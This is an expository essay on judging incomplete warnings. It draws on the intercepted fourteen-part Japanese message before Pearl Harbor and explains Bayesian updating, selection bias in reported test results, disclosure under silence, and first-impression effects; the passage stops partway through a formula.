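# Acting on partial warnings before the full evidence is known

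## What a partial warning is, and the message with one part missing

A partial warning is evidence of a possible threat of which a relevant part is missing, unclear or not yet interpreted. An intelligence service may intercept most of a message but miss the end. A monitoring system may raise an alert without giving a cause, or a safety team may have only a test report on an earlier version of the machine it is about to switch on. The recipient must choose what to do before the rest arrives, if it ever does. Acting at once may mean responding to a threat that doesn't exist, while waiting may leave too little time for a response to work. Military intelligence has long faced this problem, and some of the basic vocabulary for discussing it comes from the study of the Japanese attack on the American fleet at Pearl Harbor, Hawaii, on 7 December 1941. On the evening before the attack, officials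 in Washington had thirteen parts of a fourteen-part message from Tokyo.

### Washington, 6–7 December 1941

Japan and the United States had been negotiating since the spring over Japan's war in China and its troops in French Indochina. American codebreakers could read the cipher that the Japanese Foreign Ministry used with its ambassadors, though they had made little headway with Japanese naval codes. On 26 November Cordell Hull, the Secretary of State, handed the Japanese envoys a proposal that demanded withdrawal from both countries. Tokyo's reply began with a short notice, which the codebreakers had by the afternoon of 6 December. The record of the later congressional inquiry, ibiblio's *Appendix D. Review of the diplomatic conversations*, includes this notice. In it the foreign minister told his ambassador to expect a long memorandum in fourteen parts and said he would send a separate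 wire with the time for presenting it. Readers of the intercept therefore knew in advance how many parts to expect and that the presentation time would follow.

The first thirteen parts turned out to be in English already, according to *Pearl Harbor* (2021), a short history by the NSA, the American signals-intelligence agency. Washington had them all between seven and nine that evening, according to the Army Pearl Harbor Board's *Did U.S. leaders know that war was coming?* (1944), the secret part of the army's wartime inquiry. A little after 9:30, a naval lieutenant, Lester Schulz, carried them to President Roosevelt in his study, where the president's adviser Harry Hopkins was pacing.

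Schulz is the only witness to what followed. He told the congressional committee that Roosevelt read the papers, passed them to Hopkins and then said "in substance" that this meant war, though Schulz was not sure of the exact words. Time magazine printed "This means war" as a direct quotation. Roosevelt and Hopkins talked for perhaps five minutes about the Japanese forces around Indochina. Neither mentioned Pearl Harbor, and Schulz came away with no impression that the war would start the next day. Roosevelt tried to telephone Admiral Harold Stark, the head of the navy, but learned that he was at the theatre and decided not to have him called out of his box in case it alarmed the public. An officer who was with Stark testified that the admiral went to his White House telephone when he got home, and came back saying that conditions with Japan were critical. The committee had no evidence of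 anything else Roosevelt did that night.

Frank Knox, the Secretary of the Navy, agreed with Alwin Kramer, the officer who brought him the thirteen parts, that Tokyo was moving to end the negotiations. Knox said nothing about acting on them and asked to have them at a meeting with Hull and Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, at ten the next morning. Several admirals read them too. The army testimony conflicts. Colonel Rufus Bratton, who distributed the intercepts, said he had left a copy in a locked bag for General George Marshall, the Chief of Staff, and had gone through the text with General Sherman Miles, the head of army intelligence. Bratton's assistant swore that nobody delivered any of it before morning, and Miles's testimony fits the assistant's account better. In either case, Marshall did not see the message that night, and Miles accepted full responsibility for that, according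 to a December 1945 press report in Papers Past, New Zealand's newspaper archive.

The fourteenth part began to come in at about five in the morning, according to the U.S. Army's *Military Intelligence* (2012), and the army could have had it in English by 7:15. Between 8:30 and 9:00 a courier brought it to Bratton with the separate instruction telling the ambassador to deliver the note at one o'clock that afternoon. Bratton telephoned Marshall's quarters at once. Marshall was out riding, called back between ten and eleven, and reached his office at 11:25, according to Bratton's written record. Roosevelt had received part fourteen at about ten and remarked that it looked as if the Japanese were going to break off negotiations. This was milder than the comment Schulz remembered him making on the first thirteen parts.

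Marshall now had the full note and the hour together for the first time. He wrote a warning by hand and read it over the telephone to Stark. In Marshall's account in TimeGhost's *Marshall questioned on Pearl Harbor final warning delay (12-7-45)* (1945), Stark thought it might confuse commanders already on the alert, but then asked Marshall to have them show it to their naval colleagues. In the text, which another report in Papers Past reproduces, Marshall told the commanders that an ultimatum was due at one o'clock and that the Japanese had orders to destroy their code machine. He added, "Just what significance the hour set may have we do not know", and told them to be on the alert accordingly.

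Marshall said afterwards that he had avoided the telephone partly because the Japanese might have deduced from a call that the Americans had broken their code (Papers Past also carried this explanation). The army's radio link to Hawaii was down, so the message centre, which had promised delivery within half an hour, sent the warning by commercial telegraph to San Francisco and by commercial radio from there. According to a chronology at OTRCAT, an old-radio catalogue and not a strong source, it reached the cable office in Honolulu at 7:33 a.m. local time, not marked as a priority. The first bombs fell at 7:55. A messenger gave the telegram to the army signals officer at 11:45, and General Walter Short, the army commander in Hawaii, received the decoded text at his headquarters more than seven hours after the attack.

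An official who had all fourteen parts of the message at nine in the evening would still have had only a partial warning. The Department of State Bulletin's *Japanese Note to the United States December 7, 1941* (1941) prints the whole memorandum. Its last sentence gives notice that Japan considers it "impossible to reach an agreement through further negotiations", and the refusal of Hull's proposal comes several paragraphs earlier. Some later summaries, including the U.S. Army's, describe the note as breaking off relations, but it breaks off only negotiations and does not declare war. It treats China, Indochina and the Dutch East Indies as matters in dispute and does not mention Hawaii.

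### Three ways for a warning to be incomplete

The case is useful because it contains three different defects, which call for different remedies.

The reader of a partial warning may know that **a part is missing**. From that afternoon's notice, Washington knew that it had thirteen parts, that one was outstanding, and that the time for delivering the message would follow. Such a reader can ask what the missing part is likely to contain, and whether anything it might say would change what he should do.

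A warning may also arrive complete when **the meaning is unclear**. The one o'clock instruction was complete, and Marshall said that he could not interpret it. The War Department's message to its Pacific commanders on 27 November is a worse example, because Washington created the ambiguity itself. The Marshall Foundation's *So Little Time* (2014), a chapter from a biography of the general, describes the drafting. The message warned of "hostile action possible at any moment" and ordered reconnaissance and other measures. In the copies for Hawaii, Panama and San Francisco, someone added that these measures must not alarm the civil population or disclose intent. Short thought sabotage by Japanese residents was his main problem, ordered an alert against it, and reported this within minutes. The officials in Washington who saw his reply apparently thought it answered a different telegram, which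 was about sabotage. Short later blamed the mixed wording. But the commanders in Panama and San Francisco received the same added clause and went on full alert, so the wording can be only partly to blame. Waiting does not fix this second defect, because no more of the message is coming, so somebody has to ask what it means.

The third defect is that the reader has **only a summary or a sample**. Nobody sent the diplomatic decrypts outside the continental United States, and the Army Pearl Harbor Board judged that the messages that did go to Hawaii gave "only a small fraction" of what Washington had. Unlike Roosevelt, Short could not tell how much he was missing. A summary can also leave out doubts expressed in its sources. For the three secretaries' meeting on Sunday morning, the navy listed the locations of the major warships in the Pacific, and it placed the ships of the Japanese attack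 force in their home ports of Kure and Sasebo. They were then less than 300 miles north of Hawaii, launching aircraft. The NSA explains that American analysts with no direct evidence that a Japanese ship was at sea would usually assume it was in port. If that is how the entries came about, the list presented assumptions as locations, and the secretaries had no way to tell them from sightings.

### Signals, noise and two kinds of error

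Roberta Wohlstetter, an American historian of intelligence, introduced the subject's best-known terms, signals and noise, in *Pearl Harbor: Warning and Decision* (1962). Signals are observations caused by the threat, and noise is all the other observations that arrive with them. She argued that the Americans had plenty of signals before the attack but far more noise, and that it is easy to tell the two apart only afterwards, when everyone knows which threat was real.

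Noise in this sense can be accurate. The Japanese convoys that British patrols saw heading into the Gulf of Siam were real and were going to war, but they drew Washington's attention away from Hawaii. Other noise was wrong. American Heritage's *Pearl Harbor* (2025) recounts that on 26 November the navy's radio unit in Hawaii reported signs of carrier aircraft in the Marshall Islands, while a report from the Philippines placed all known carriers in Japanese home waters. The striking force had just sailed from the Kuriles and was steaming east under radio silence. Japanese operators also created noise deliberately, sending dummy traffic so that ships at sea would seem to be at home. The volume of messages added to the noise, with the army and the navy each handling about 25 diplomatic messages a day.

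The Army Pearl Harbor Board had taken a harsher view in 1944. It held that the War Department "had the information" and needed only to pass it to Short or give him orders based on it. On this view, the disaster came more from failing to pass information on than from failing to sort it. The two views conflict less than they seem to. The board is convincing on whether war was close, since the intercepts made that plain by early December. Wohlstetter's account is better on where the first attack would come, because the intercepts contained almost nothing about that. Fuller information would have given Short stronger grounds for a general alert, but not for expecting carriers from the north.

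A false alarm is a warning or response with no threat behind it. A miss is a threat that draws no timely warning or response. Washington had a false alarm a week before the attack on Pearl Harbor. Colonel Otis Sadtler, an army communications officer, told the board that he and his colleagues had thought Japan might declare war on Sunday 30 November, and that this "proved to be a 'dud'". The attack itself was a miss for the garrison in Hawaii because Marshall's warning, though correct, arrived too late.

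Lead time is how long before the harm a response must begin in order to work. The attack began at 1:25 p.m. Washington time. Roosevelt therefore read the thirteen parts about sixteen hours ahead, Bratton had the one o'clock instruction about four and a half hours ahead, and Marshall reached his desk with two hours left. The army still had time for a three-hour measure when Bratton picked up the telephone, but not by the time Marshall sat down. The measures that Marshall later said Short should have taken differ widely in lead time. Placing ammunition beside the anti-aircraft guns and having pilots ready for a first flight can be arranged quickly. Long-range ocean patrols take longer, since they help only if the aircraft are out before the enemy launches. Someone must also interpret what the equipment detects. An army radar crew on Oahu picked up the incoming planes that morning, but the duty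 officer took them for American bombers.

### Bayes' rule in odds form

How far should a piece of evidence move a belief? Bayes' rule, the standard answer in probability theory, is simplest in terms of odds. The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so that 50% is 1 to 1 and 90% is 9 to 1. The rule is then a multiplication:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

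The prior odds come from the prior probability, which is how likely the threat seemed before the new evidence. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the threat is real than if it is not. Evidence that is equally probable either way has a ratio of 1 and should not change anyone's estimate of the threat, however dramatic it looks. A second piece of evidence multiplies the odds again, but its ratio has to take the first piece as given, so five copies of the same intercept count only once.

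Suppose, with invented numbers, that on the afternoon of 6 December an official puts the probability of war within days at 50%, or odds of 1 to 1. That evening he reads thirteen parts of grievance and refusal, and judges that a government about to fight is nine times as likely to send such a text as a government that is only bargaining hard. His odds rise to 9 to 1, a probability of 90%, and "this means war" is a fair summary.

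Suppose he also thinks that a war, if it comes, has a 5% chance of opening with a raid on Hawaii, or odds of 1 to 19. The note is no more probable before a raid on Hawaii than before a landing in Malaya, so its likelihood ratio for this second question is 1 and the odds don't change. The overall probability of a raid on Hawaii rises from 2.5% to 4.5%, but only because war has become more likely. The one o'clock instruction could have been stronger evidence, since that hour is early morning in Honolulu and the middle of the night in Malaya. If he had thought the instruction three times as probable before a raid on Hawaii as before a landing in Malaya, the odds would have become 3 to 19, or a probability of about 14% if war came. Kramer, who delivered the instruction to Hull's office, did connect the hour with a military operation, but it was the one against Malaya. Whether 14%, or even 4.5%,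 is enough to justify manning the guns depends on how burdensome that is and how much harm a surprise attack would do, and Bayes' rule doesn't take either into account.

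## What the missing part can tell before it arrives

The official in that example revised his odds using only the text of the thirteen parts, though he also knew that a fourteenth existed and had not arrived. Whether its absence should have changed his odds depends on why it was missing. If static had kept the Americans from receiving it, its absence would be no evidence about its contents. If Tokyo was deliberately holding it back, it probably contained something Tokyo did not want anyone to read early, so the delay was itself a mild warning. The selection rule is the process that determines which part of the evidence reaches the reader. A reader who ignores it can draw badly wrong conclusions even when all the evidence he has is true.

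### Why Monty Hall's choice of door matters

The usual demonstration is a puzzle about a game show. Steve Selvin posed it, and Marilyn vos Savant made it famous years later in her magazine column (*Robust Probability Updating*, 2015). A contestant chooses one of three doors, knowing that one hides a car and the other two hide goats. The host, Monty Hall, knows where the car is. He opens one of the other two doors, always one with a goat, and lets the contestant switch to the other closed door. Suppose the contestant chose door 1 and Monty opened door 3. The car must be behind door 1 or door 2, but the fact that these were equally likely at the start doesn't make them equally likely now.

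The likelihood ratio instead gives odds of 2 to 1 in favour of switching. If the car is behind door 2, Monty had to open door 3. If it is behind door 1, he could have opened either of the other doors, and if he decides by tossing a coin, he opens door 3 half the time. What the contestant saw is therefore twice as probable if the car is behind door 2. The tempting argument starts from the fact that the car is not behind door 3. The fact that Monty opened that door is more informative, because his choice depended on where the car was.

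Monty may not toss a coin. Let q be the probability that he opens door 3 when the car is behind door 1. Once he opens door 3, the chance that the car is behind door 1 is q/(1 + q). This is one third if he tosses a coin, one half if he opens door 3 whenever he can, and zero if he avoids it whenever he can. A contestant who doesn't know Monty's habits knows only that the chance is between zero and one half, but he should still switch, because no value of q makes door 1 the better choice. Not knowing the selection rule does harm only when the best action differs among the plausible rules.

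### When a reader may ignore the selection rule

The statistician Glenn Shafer argued in 1985 that updates of this kind need a protocol, an account of what the informant could have said in each circumstance. Grünwald and Halpern, in *Updating Probabilities* (2003), worked out when a reader can update correctly without a protocol. Their "naive space" is the list of possible states of the world, such as the three positions of the car. Their "sophisticated space" pairs each state with each message the informant might give in it. Updating in the sophisticated space gives the right answer, but the reader often doesn't know the probabilities of these pairs and sometimes can't list the possible messages. The shortcut is to stay in the naive space, remove the states that the message rules out and scale up the probabilities of the rest.

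Statisticians have a name for the condition under which the shortcut is correct: coarsening at random. The informant "coarsens" the truth by replacing the exact state with a true but vaguer message. For any message m, and any two states s and t that m leaves open, the condition is

P(m | s) = P(m | t)

The shortcut works only if the message is equally probable in every state it does not rule out. If Monty tosses a coin when he has a choice of doors, he opens door 3 with probability 1 in one of the remaining states and one half in the other, so the shortcut fails.

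Few situations meet the condition. Grünwald and Halpern prove that it is certain to hold only if the possible messages never overlap, so that exactly one message fits each state. "Door 1 or door 2" and "door 1 or door 3" overlap at door 1, and according to *Safe Probability* (2016) this overlap makes the shortcut unsafe whatever Monty's habits are. If he opens door 3 whenever he can, for example, one half is the correct answer after he opens door 3. But if he opens door 2, the car is certainly behind door 3, and one half is wrong.

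In one common mechanism, somebody picks an instrument without regard to the state of the world, and the informant passes on whatever it shows. This satisfies the condition even when messages overlap. A storm that silences one of five listening stations works this way, as long as storms are no likelier when the enemy is sailing. The reader cannot confirm from the messages that they were produced like this. Grünwald and Halpern cite a 1997 proof by Gill, van der Laan and Robins that any pattern of messages is compatible with coarsening at random. They add that the fit often requires giving zero probability to states the reader had thought possible, in which case his prior knowledge gives him good grounds to reject it. Studying the fragment more closely will not reveal how it was selected, so he has to ask how it reached him. If nobody can tell him, *Robust Probability Updating* offers update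 rules designed for an unknown mechanism.

### Four tests, three reported passes

Suppose a dangerous system fails each safety test with probability 0.5 and a safe one with probability 0.1, independently of the other tests. Engineers ran four tests, and their report lists three passes and omits the fourth result.

If the fourth result went missing by chance, the reader can update on the three passes alone. The probability of three passes is 0.5³ = 0.125 for a dangerous system and 0.9³ = 0.729 for a safe one, so the likelihood ratio for danger is about 0.17. A reader who initially thought the system was 50% likely to be dangerous would lower that to about 15%.

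If the engineers instead report every pass and withhold every failure, three reported passes mean that the system failed the other test. One failure in four tests can happen in four ways, so its probability is 4 × 0.5⁴ = 0.25 for a dangerous system and 4 × 0.1 × 0.9³ ≈ 0.29 for a safe one. The ratio is about 0.86, so the reader's probability that the system is dangerous falls only from 50% to 46%. The three passes are still evidence of safety, but a dangerous system is five times as likely to fail a test, so the failure cancels nearly all the reassurance. The table covers some other selection rules, each for a reader who starts at 50% and knows that there were four tests.

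| What reaches the reader | Selection rule | Probability if dangerous | Probability if safe | Likelihood ratio | Probability of danger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three passes | Chance removes one result | 0.125 | 0.729 | 0.17 | 15% |
| Three passes | The sender picks the best three | 0.313 | 0.948 | 0.33 | 25% |
| Three passes | The sender withholds failures | 0.25 | 0.292 | 0.86 | 46% |
| One failure | Chance removes three results | 0.5 | 0.1 | 5 | 83% |
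| One failure | The sender withholds passes | 0.25 | 0.292 | 0.86 | 46% |

A sender who picks the best three results does less damage than one who withholds failures, because the result he leaves out may well be another pass. The bottom two rows matter more for warnings. An alarm that sounds only at a failure withholds passes. Someone who hears it once and forgets the three tests at which it stayed quiet will put the danger at 83%, when the right figure is 46%. A reader who knows that his source hides failures should also put it at 46%, because he can reconstruct the same record of three passes and one failure as someone who remembers the quiet tests.

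Coarsening at random explains the first and third rows. The message "tests 1, 2 and 3 passed" is consistent with two full records, one in which test 4 passed and one in which it failed. If results are lost at random, the message is equally probable under both records. Under the withholding rule, the message is certain if test 4 failed and impossible if it passed.

A reader who does not know how many tests were run cannot make any of these corrections. If a report lists only three passes, the reader cannot tell whether there were three tests or ten. General Short likewise could not tell how many intercepts had failed to reach Hawaii.

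### Silence as bad news

In 1981 two economists, Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom, separately argued that nobody would leave out a good result, so readers should take silence as bad news. Grossman considered sellers who know the quality of their goods. Suppose quality runs from 1 to 5, each value equally likely, and a seller can prove his number or keep quiet but cannot lie. If every seller kept quiet, buyers would assume the average, 3, so sellers with a 4 or a 5 do better to speak. The remaining silent sellers have a 1, 2 or 3, with an average of 2, so the 3s speak as well. The average then falls to 1.5, and the 2s speak too. Only the 1s have nothing to gain from speaking, so a buyer should assume that a silent seller has a 1.

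The argument holds only if disclosure itself does not burden the sender, and the reader knows that the sender has the information and wants to make a good impression. The last two conditions often fail for warnings. As a general practice, Washington did not send the diplomatic decrypts to Hawaii, whether they were alarming or dull, so Short could not have inferred from the silence that the news was bad. Silence is also weaker evidence when the sender may have nothing to disclose. Suppose there is one chance in five that the engineers never obtained a fourth result, and that otherwise they would have reported a pass and withheld a failure. Silence about the fourth test then has probability 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6 if the system is dangerous and 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.28 if it is safe. Even this fairly small chance of an innocent explanation lowers the likelihood ratio of the silence from 5 to about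 2.1. Combined with the three passes, this gives a ratio of 0.37, so a reader who started at a 50% probability of danger ends at 27%.

In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) used a laboratory game to test whether people draw the inference when the conditions for it hold. A sender with private information chose whether to disclose it to a receiver, who then acted on the disclosure or the lack of one. The experimenters also asked both players about their beliefs. Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. How much they withheld was closely related to how they expected receivers to act, and those expectations were accurate on average. The unravelling stopped short because many receivers were not sceptical enough about what senders had withheld.

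Jin and colleagues found this excess trust when receivers got no repeated feedback. Shoppers may get such feedback, but officials who deal with rare threats seldom learn what was withheld from them, and they learn it late. There is therefore little reason to expect officials to do better than the receivers in the game, though a laboratory game is only indirect evidence about them. A column on the experiments at VoxEU, an economics site, recommends that policymakers help customers "to understand the sound of silence". A test report, including a red-team report on an AI model, could help its readers simply by listing the tests that were run but left out, with a reason for each omission.

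### What the reader can expect from the rest

A reader who has allowed for the selection rule may still feel sure that the missing part will make things look worse. Probability theory limits how far he can coherently think so. If the missing part will turn out to be either A or B, then

P(threat) = P(A) × P(threat | A) + P(B) × P(threat | B)

If a person's beliefs are coherent, the probability he holds today equals the average of the probabilities he might hold tomorrow, each weighted by how likely he thinks it is. This principle, called conservation of expected evidence, means he can't expect the missing part of a warning to raise or lower his probability on average.

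A reader who has seen three passes and believes that the fourth result went missing by chance puts the danger at 14.6%. He should expect the fourth test to be a failure with probability 0.146 × 0.5 + 0.854 × 0.1, or about 16%. A failure would raise his probability of danger to 46%, and a pass would lower it to about 9%. The small chance of a large rise exactly balances the large chance of a small fall. The fourth result will probably reassure him, but he can't expect it to reassure him on average, because then he should feel reassured already.

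The same holds for alarm. If an official on 6 December was certain that part fourteen would show that war was close, he had no reason to wait for it before raising his estimate of the chance of war. If he only thought this likely, he should have been ready to become noticeably calmer if part fourteen was mild. A reader who treats the absence of a report as a sign of danger must treat its arrival as somewhat reassuring, at least on average over what it might contain.

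The principle also gives a practical way to check whether a reader has overlooked how a source selects its reports. Suppose a source withholds failures and a reader takes every report at face value. He hears of passes or he hears nothing, so his estimate of the danger only ever falls. If one source's reports always move a reader in the same direction, and he could have predicted this, he has probably not accounted for how the source chooses what to send.

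Grünwald and Halpern discuss a case, devised by Bas van Fraassen in 1981, in which a well-known updating method goes wrong after a radio message is cut off. Judy Benjamin is lost in a region with a Blue half and a Red half. Each half has a headquarters company area and a second company area, and she thinks the four areas equally likely. Her headquarters radios that it can't be sure where she is, but that if she is in Red territory, the odds are 3 to 1 that she is in the headquarters company area. Then the radio gives out. Most people think her probability of being in Blue territory should stay at one half. The method of minimum relative entropy, which picks the new probabilities that fit the message and depart least from the old ones, raises it to about 53%. It would raise it for any odds except 1 to 1. Judy could therefore have known before the call that her probability of being in Blue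 territory would rise or stay the same but never fall, which violates conservation of expected evidence.

When constructed in one reasonable way, the sophisticated space gives the intuitive answer of one half. But constructing it requires a list of everything headquarters might have said and when. Judy, like most people who receive a broken message, would probably not have made such a list before the message arrived.

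### Evidence that the reader knows of but lacks

Often the reader knows that more evidence exists but not what it might be. Philosophers call this unpossessed evidence, and they disagree about how it affects the beliefs of someone who lacks it.

The dispute goes back to cases Gilbert Harman published in 1968 and 1973, which Madison quotes at length in *On Social Defeat*. In one, Jill reads in a newspaper that an assassin has killed a political leader. The report is true, and the reporter saw the killing. The leader's associates, who fear a coup, have announced on national television that the bullet killed a secret service man instead, but Jill has not heard the announcement. Harman held that Jill's belief that the leader is dead is true and justified but is not knowledge, because other people have evidence that she lacks.

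Madison is not persuaded, arguing that Jill was lucky to get the evidence she did, but that this kind of luck is compatible with knowledge because, given that evidence, it was no accident that her belief was true. If her method is described more broadly, as trusting the news, then she could easily have ended up with a false belief, which explains why she lacks knowledge without any special appeal to what other people know. Goldberg (2024), in *Unpossessed evidence revisited*, rejects Harman's view that the missing evidence destroys Jill's knowledge but leaves her justification intact. Goldberg argues that the missing evidence either has no bearing on whether she knows or undermines her knowledge by undermining her justification.

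The second option rests on what Goldberg calls normative defeat, in which a fact that a person should have known can count against his belief even though he did not know it. Madison reports Goldberg's example of a daycare worker who has lost track of a child. She should have known where the child was, even if she can no longer find out. On this view, an officer whose job is to collect the intercepts is not justified in believing that all is quiet just because the intercepts on his desk are quiet. Madison instead asks how easily a belief formed on that basis could have been false. Both views give the officer a reason to send for the rest of the intercepts. But these may mislead him, as in Jill's case, where the evidence she lacked was a lie and would have made her less accurate. The dummy radio traffic of 1941 was also misleading, and an analyst was better off without it unless he knew it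 was fake.

Nathan Ballantyne raised a broader problem in 2015 and developed it in his book *Knowing Our Limits* (2019). On controversial questions, most people know that they have not examined a great deal of the evidence and that some of it probably counts against their views. Unless they have a reason to discount that evidence, they should be less confident. Sometimes they have one, as when tobacco companies paid for the research on whether nicotine is addictive, but Ballantyne thinks that often they do not. Fantl (2020), in a review also titled *Knowing Our Limits*, replies that a person need not be able to say what is wrong with contrary evidence to discount it. Someone who sees a trick proof that 2 equals 1 may be unable to find the error, but his evidence as a whole still supports believing that there is one.

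Both are right, but about different fragments. The existence of unread material is only a weak reason for doubt. Someone who has read one history of Pearl Harbor knows there are archives he has never opened, but he has no reason to doubt that the attack took place. The reason for doubt is much stronger when competent people have read the material and think it counts against what he believes. So for an official with part of a warning, the most useful question about the unread part is who has seen it and what they now think. Fantl's reply helps him only if the evidence he has is already strong, and with a partial warning it usually isn't.

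Evidence that someone else has evidence for a claim does not always support the claim. Fitelson (2011), in *Evidence of evidence is not (necessarily) evidence*, shows this with a counterexample to Richard Feldman's 2007 slogan, "evidence of evidence is evidence." John has seen a card drawn at random, and everyone else knows only that it is black. This doubles the chance that John has seen the ace of spades, from 1 in 52 to 1 in 26, and seeing it would give him conclusive evidence that the card is an ace. But the chance that the card is an ace remains 1 in 13, because its being black also rules out the two red aces. The slogan can fail even when John's evidence is added to one's own. Seeing Joe's full head of white hair makes it more likely that John, who knows Joe's age, has evidence that Joe is over 35, and being over 35 makes baldness more likely. But anyone who has seen Joe's hair knows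 that he is not bald.

Feldman had meanwhile moved to a weaker claim, that anyone who has evidence that another person has evidence for something also has some evidence for that thing. Fitelson rejects this too. Juan Comesaña and Eyal Tal reply that the claim survives his counterexample, but only because it is trivially true, and they defend a fourth version. Moretti (2016), in *Tal and Comesaña on evidence of evidence*, argues that the fourth version is false. McCutcheon, in *On a No Defeat Evidence Principle of Tal and Comesaña*, thinks that Moretti's objection fails and offers another that he believes succeeds.

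*Evidence of evidence is evidence under screening-off* describes an important class of cases in which the slogan holds. In these cases, the news bears on the threat only through what the other person has seen, so anyone who already knew what that person had seen would learn nothing more about the threat from the news. A garrison commander who hears that headquarters has received an alarming intercept is normally in this position. The card case is different because the colour bears on the answer directly, by excluding two of the aces. An officer in Hawaii who heard in December 1941 that Washington was studying convoys off Indochina would have faced a similar problem. The news would have made it more likely that Washington had evidence of a coming Japanese attack, but it would also have pointed to a target thousands of miles from Hawaii.

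Screening-off also shows when a colleague's alarm adds no evidence about what will happen. An official who had read the same thirteen parts as Knox and Kramer could take their agreement as a sign that he had understood the text correctly, but not as further evidence of what Japan would do.

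## How a first reading of unclear evidence shapes later ones

The order of the evidence made no difference in the calculations so far, because likelihood ratios can be multiplied in any order. But this assumes that a reader would judge each report the same way whenever it arrived. Experiments going back to the 1940s suggest that people often don't, and that an early guess from poor evidence can make them worse at interpreting better evidence later.

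### Pictures that come into focus

Jerome Bruner and Mary Potter published the best-known of these experiments in 1964. They showed viewers eight colour slides, including a dog on grass, a fire hydrant and a motorway junction seen from the air, and brought each one gradually into focus. Some viewers started from severe blur and others from medium or light blur, and the focusing took 13, 35 or 122 seconds. It always stopped at the same point, short of full focus, and the viewers then reported what they saw. Rabin and Schrag (1999) report in *First Impressions Matter* that, among the roughly 90 participants, fewer than a quarter of those who started from severe blur identified the pictures, compared with more than half of those who started from light blur. Everyone finished with the same image, so seeing blurrier versions first had made viewers worse at identifying it.

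Bruner and Potter proposed that people guess from poor cues and then find the guess hard to give up. *Perception*, a chapter by the CIA officer Richards Heuer, applies this to intelligence work. When a picture comes into focus slowly, no single change contradicts the guess, so the viewer fits each new view into the old interpretation. Heuer suggests that an analyst who follows a crisis from its first unclear reports may therefore be worse placed to understand it than a policymaker who looks at it later.

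The effect has held up for blurred pictures. In *Object Recognition's Garden Path*, Rohrlich, Huang and colleagues (2020) printed 30 line drawings at five levels of blur and asked 40 students to identify each one in a series that ended with its clearest version. On a first view, the students recognised 26% of the drawings at the blurriest level and 79% at the clearest. With one exception, they did worse at every level on drawings they had already seen in a blurrier form. The effect was about one standard deviation, which is large for psychology. Such comparisons can mislead if the experimenter counts only pictures still unrecognised at the last step, because viewers who started with blurrier versions have already recognised the easy ones. Rohrlich and colleagues avoided this by counting a drawing as recognised from the first correct answer onwards. In another experiment, they put up to seven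 other pictures between two views of the same object, and the harm persisted over gaps of up to 105 seconds.

When Rohrlich and colleagues showed only scattered squares of each picture instead of blurring it, and added more squares at every step, earlier views made no statistically significant difference. They think a blurred image does harm because it has a definite overall shape, which the viewer can organise wrongly, for example by taking two suitcases for one camera. Fragments suggest no such shape. Their students were also about as likely to be right after making no guess (43%) as after a wrong one (44%), which suggests that the harm comes from how people first see the picture rather than from committing to an answer. If the same is true of messages, a vague but complete warning may harm later judgment more than a clear one with a part missing. This is a large extrapolation from pictures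 to prose, and nobody seems to have tested it directly.

### Withdrawn evidence, order and the leading option

People can also keep a first reading after the evidence for it has been discredited. In 1975 Lee Ross, Mark Lepper and Michael Hubbard asked people to tell real suicide notes from fake ones, and told them at random that they had done well or badly. The experimenters then admitted that the scores were invented, but those told they had done well still rated their ability higher than those told they had done badly. The usual explanation is that people had already thought of reasons for their score, and kept believing those reasons after learning it was fake.

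A correction usually removes most of a false report's influence, but not all of it. In 2020, Nathan Walter and Riva Tukachinsky pooled 32 studies of corrected misinformation, with 6,527 participants, and found that the remaining influence was small on average, a correlation of about 0.05. Corrections worked less well when the first report came from a credible source, when people had heard it several times, or when the correction came late, and all three conditions are common when an agency withdraws a warning.

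In a 1992 review of research on the order of evidence, Robin Hogarth and Hillel Einhorn found that people who judge a set of simple items only at the end tend to give too much weight to the first ones, while people who revise their estimate after each item tend to give too much to the last. They proposed that a report against a belief lowers a person's confidence by a share of its current level, and a report in favour raises it by a share of the gap to certainty. If someone is 50% confident that a danger is real and both shares are one half, an alarming report followed by a reassuring one raises their confidence to 75% and then lowers it to 37.5%. In the opposite order, their confidence falls to 25% and then rises to 62.5%. Bayes' rule would give the same answer for both orders.

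So the first report does not always outweigh later ones. An analyst who issues a new figure every day may overreact to each day's report and still keep the same basic picture of what the enemy is doing. The American intelligence community's review of its own work before the 1973 Arab-Israeli war, which Heuer quotes in *Perception*, describes analysts hastily comparing each day's material with the previous day's and producing reports in "assembly line fashion". They seldom went back over the accumulated evidence as a whole.

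J. Edward Russo and his colleagues measured how much people favour the leading option when they judge new evidence. In their experiments, people compare two options, such as two restaurants, one attribute at a time. After each attribute, they rate which option it favours and say which is now leading. A control group rates the same attributes without building up a preference. On a nine-point scale, those choosing typically rate a new attribute about half a point to a point more favourable to the leader than the control group does. Each shift is modest, but they add up. In 2006 Russo, Kurt Carlson and Margaret Meloy put an attribute favouring the weaker option first, and many people chose that option even though it was worse by their own earlier ratings.

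The same evidence can push people further apart when they start with opposite views. Rabin and Schrag describe an experiment by Scott Plous (1991), who gave supporters and opponents of nuclear technology identical accounts of the Three Mile Island reactor accident and of a false military alert that could have led to the launch of American missiles. Among supporters, 54% became more favourable and 7% less favourable, while 45% of opponents became more hostile and 7% less hostile. An opponent could read the false alert as a near-disaster, while a supporter could read it as proof that the safeguards had worked. These changes were self-reported, and a large share of both groups reported no change. Rabin and Schrag also note that later attempts to reproduce the original experiment of this type gave more mixed results.

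In a 1983 experiment by John Darley and Paget Gross, seventy students estimated a nine-year-old girl's reading level after a film showed her in either a poor or a prosperous neighbourhood. Among students who saw only this film, estimates for the two neighbourhoods differed by 0.39 of a school grade. The others also saw a second film, in which she answered questions with mixed success. This film was the same for everyone and gave far better evidence of her ability, but their estimates differed by 0.96 of a grade. Their impression from the first film had shaped how they interpreted the second.

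Rabin and Schrag built a model to find out whether enough further evidence would correct such errors. A person considers two hypotheses, equally likely at first, and receives a series of independent signals, each of which points to the true one with probability θ. When a signal goes against what he currently believes, he misreads it as support with probability q, and he doesn't know that he does this. Suppose he has come to believe the false hypothesis. He then sees apparent support for it with probability

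(1 − θ) + qθ

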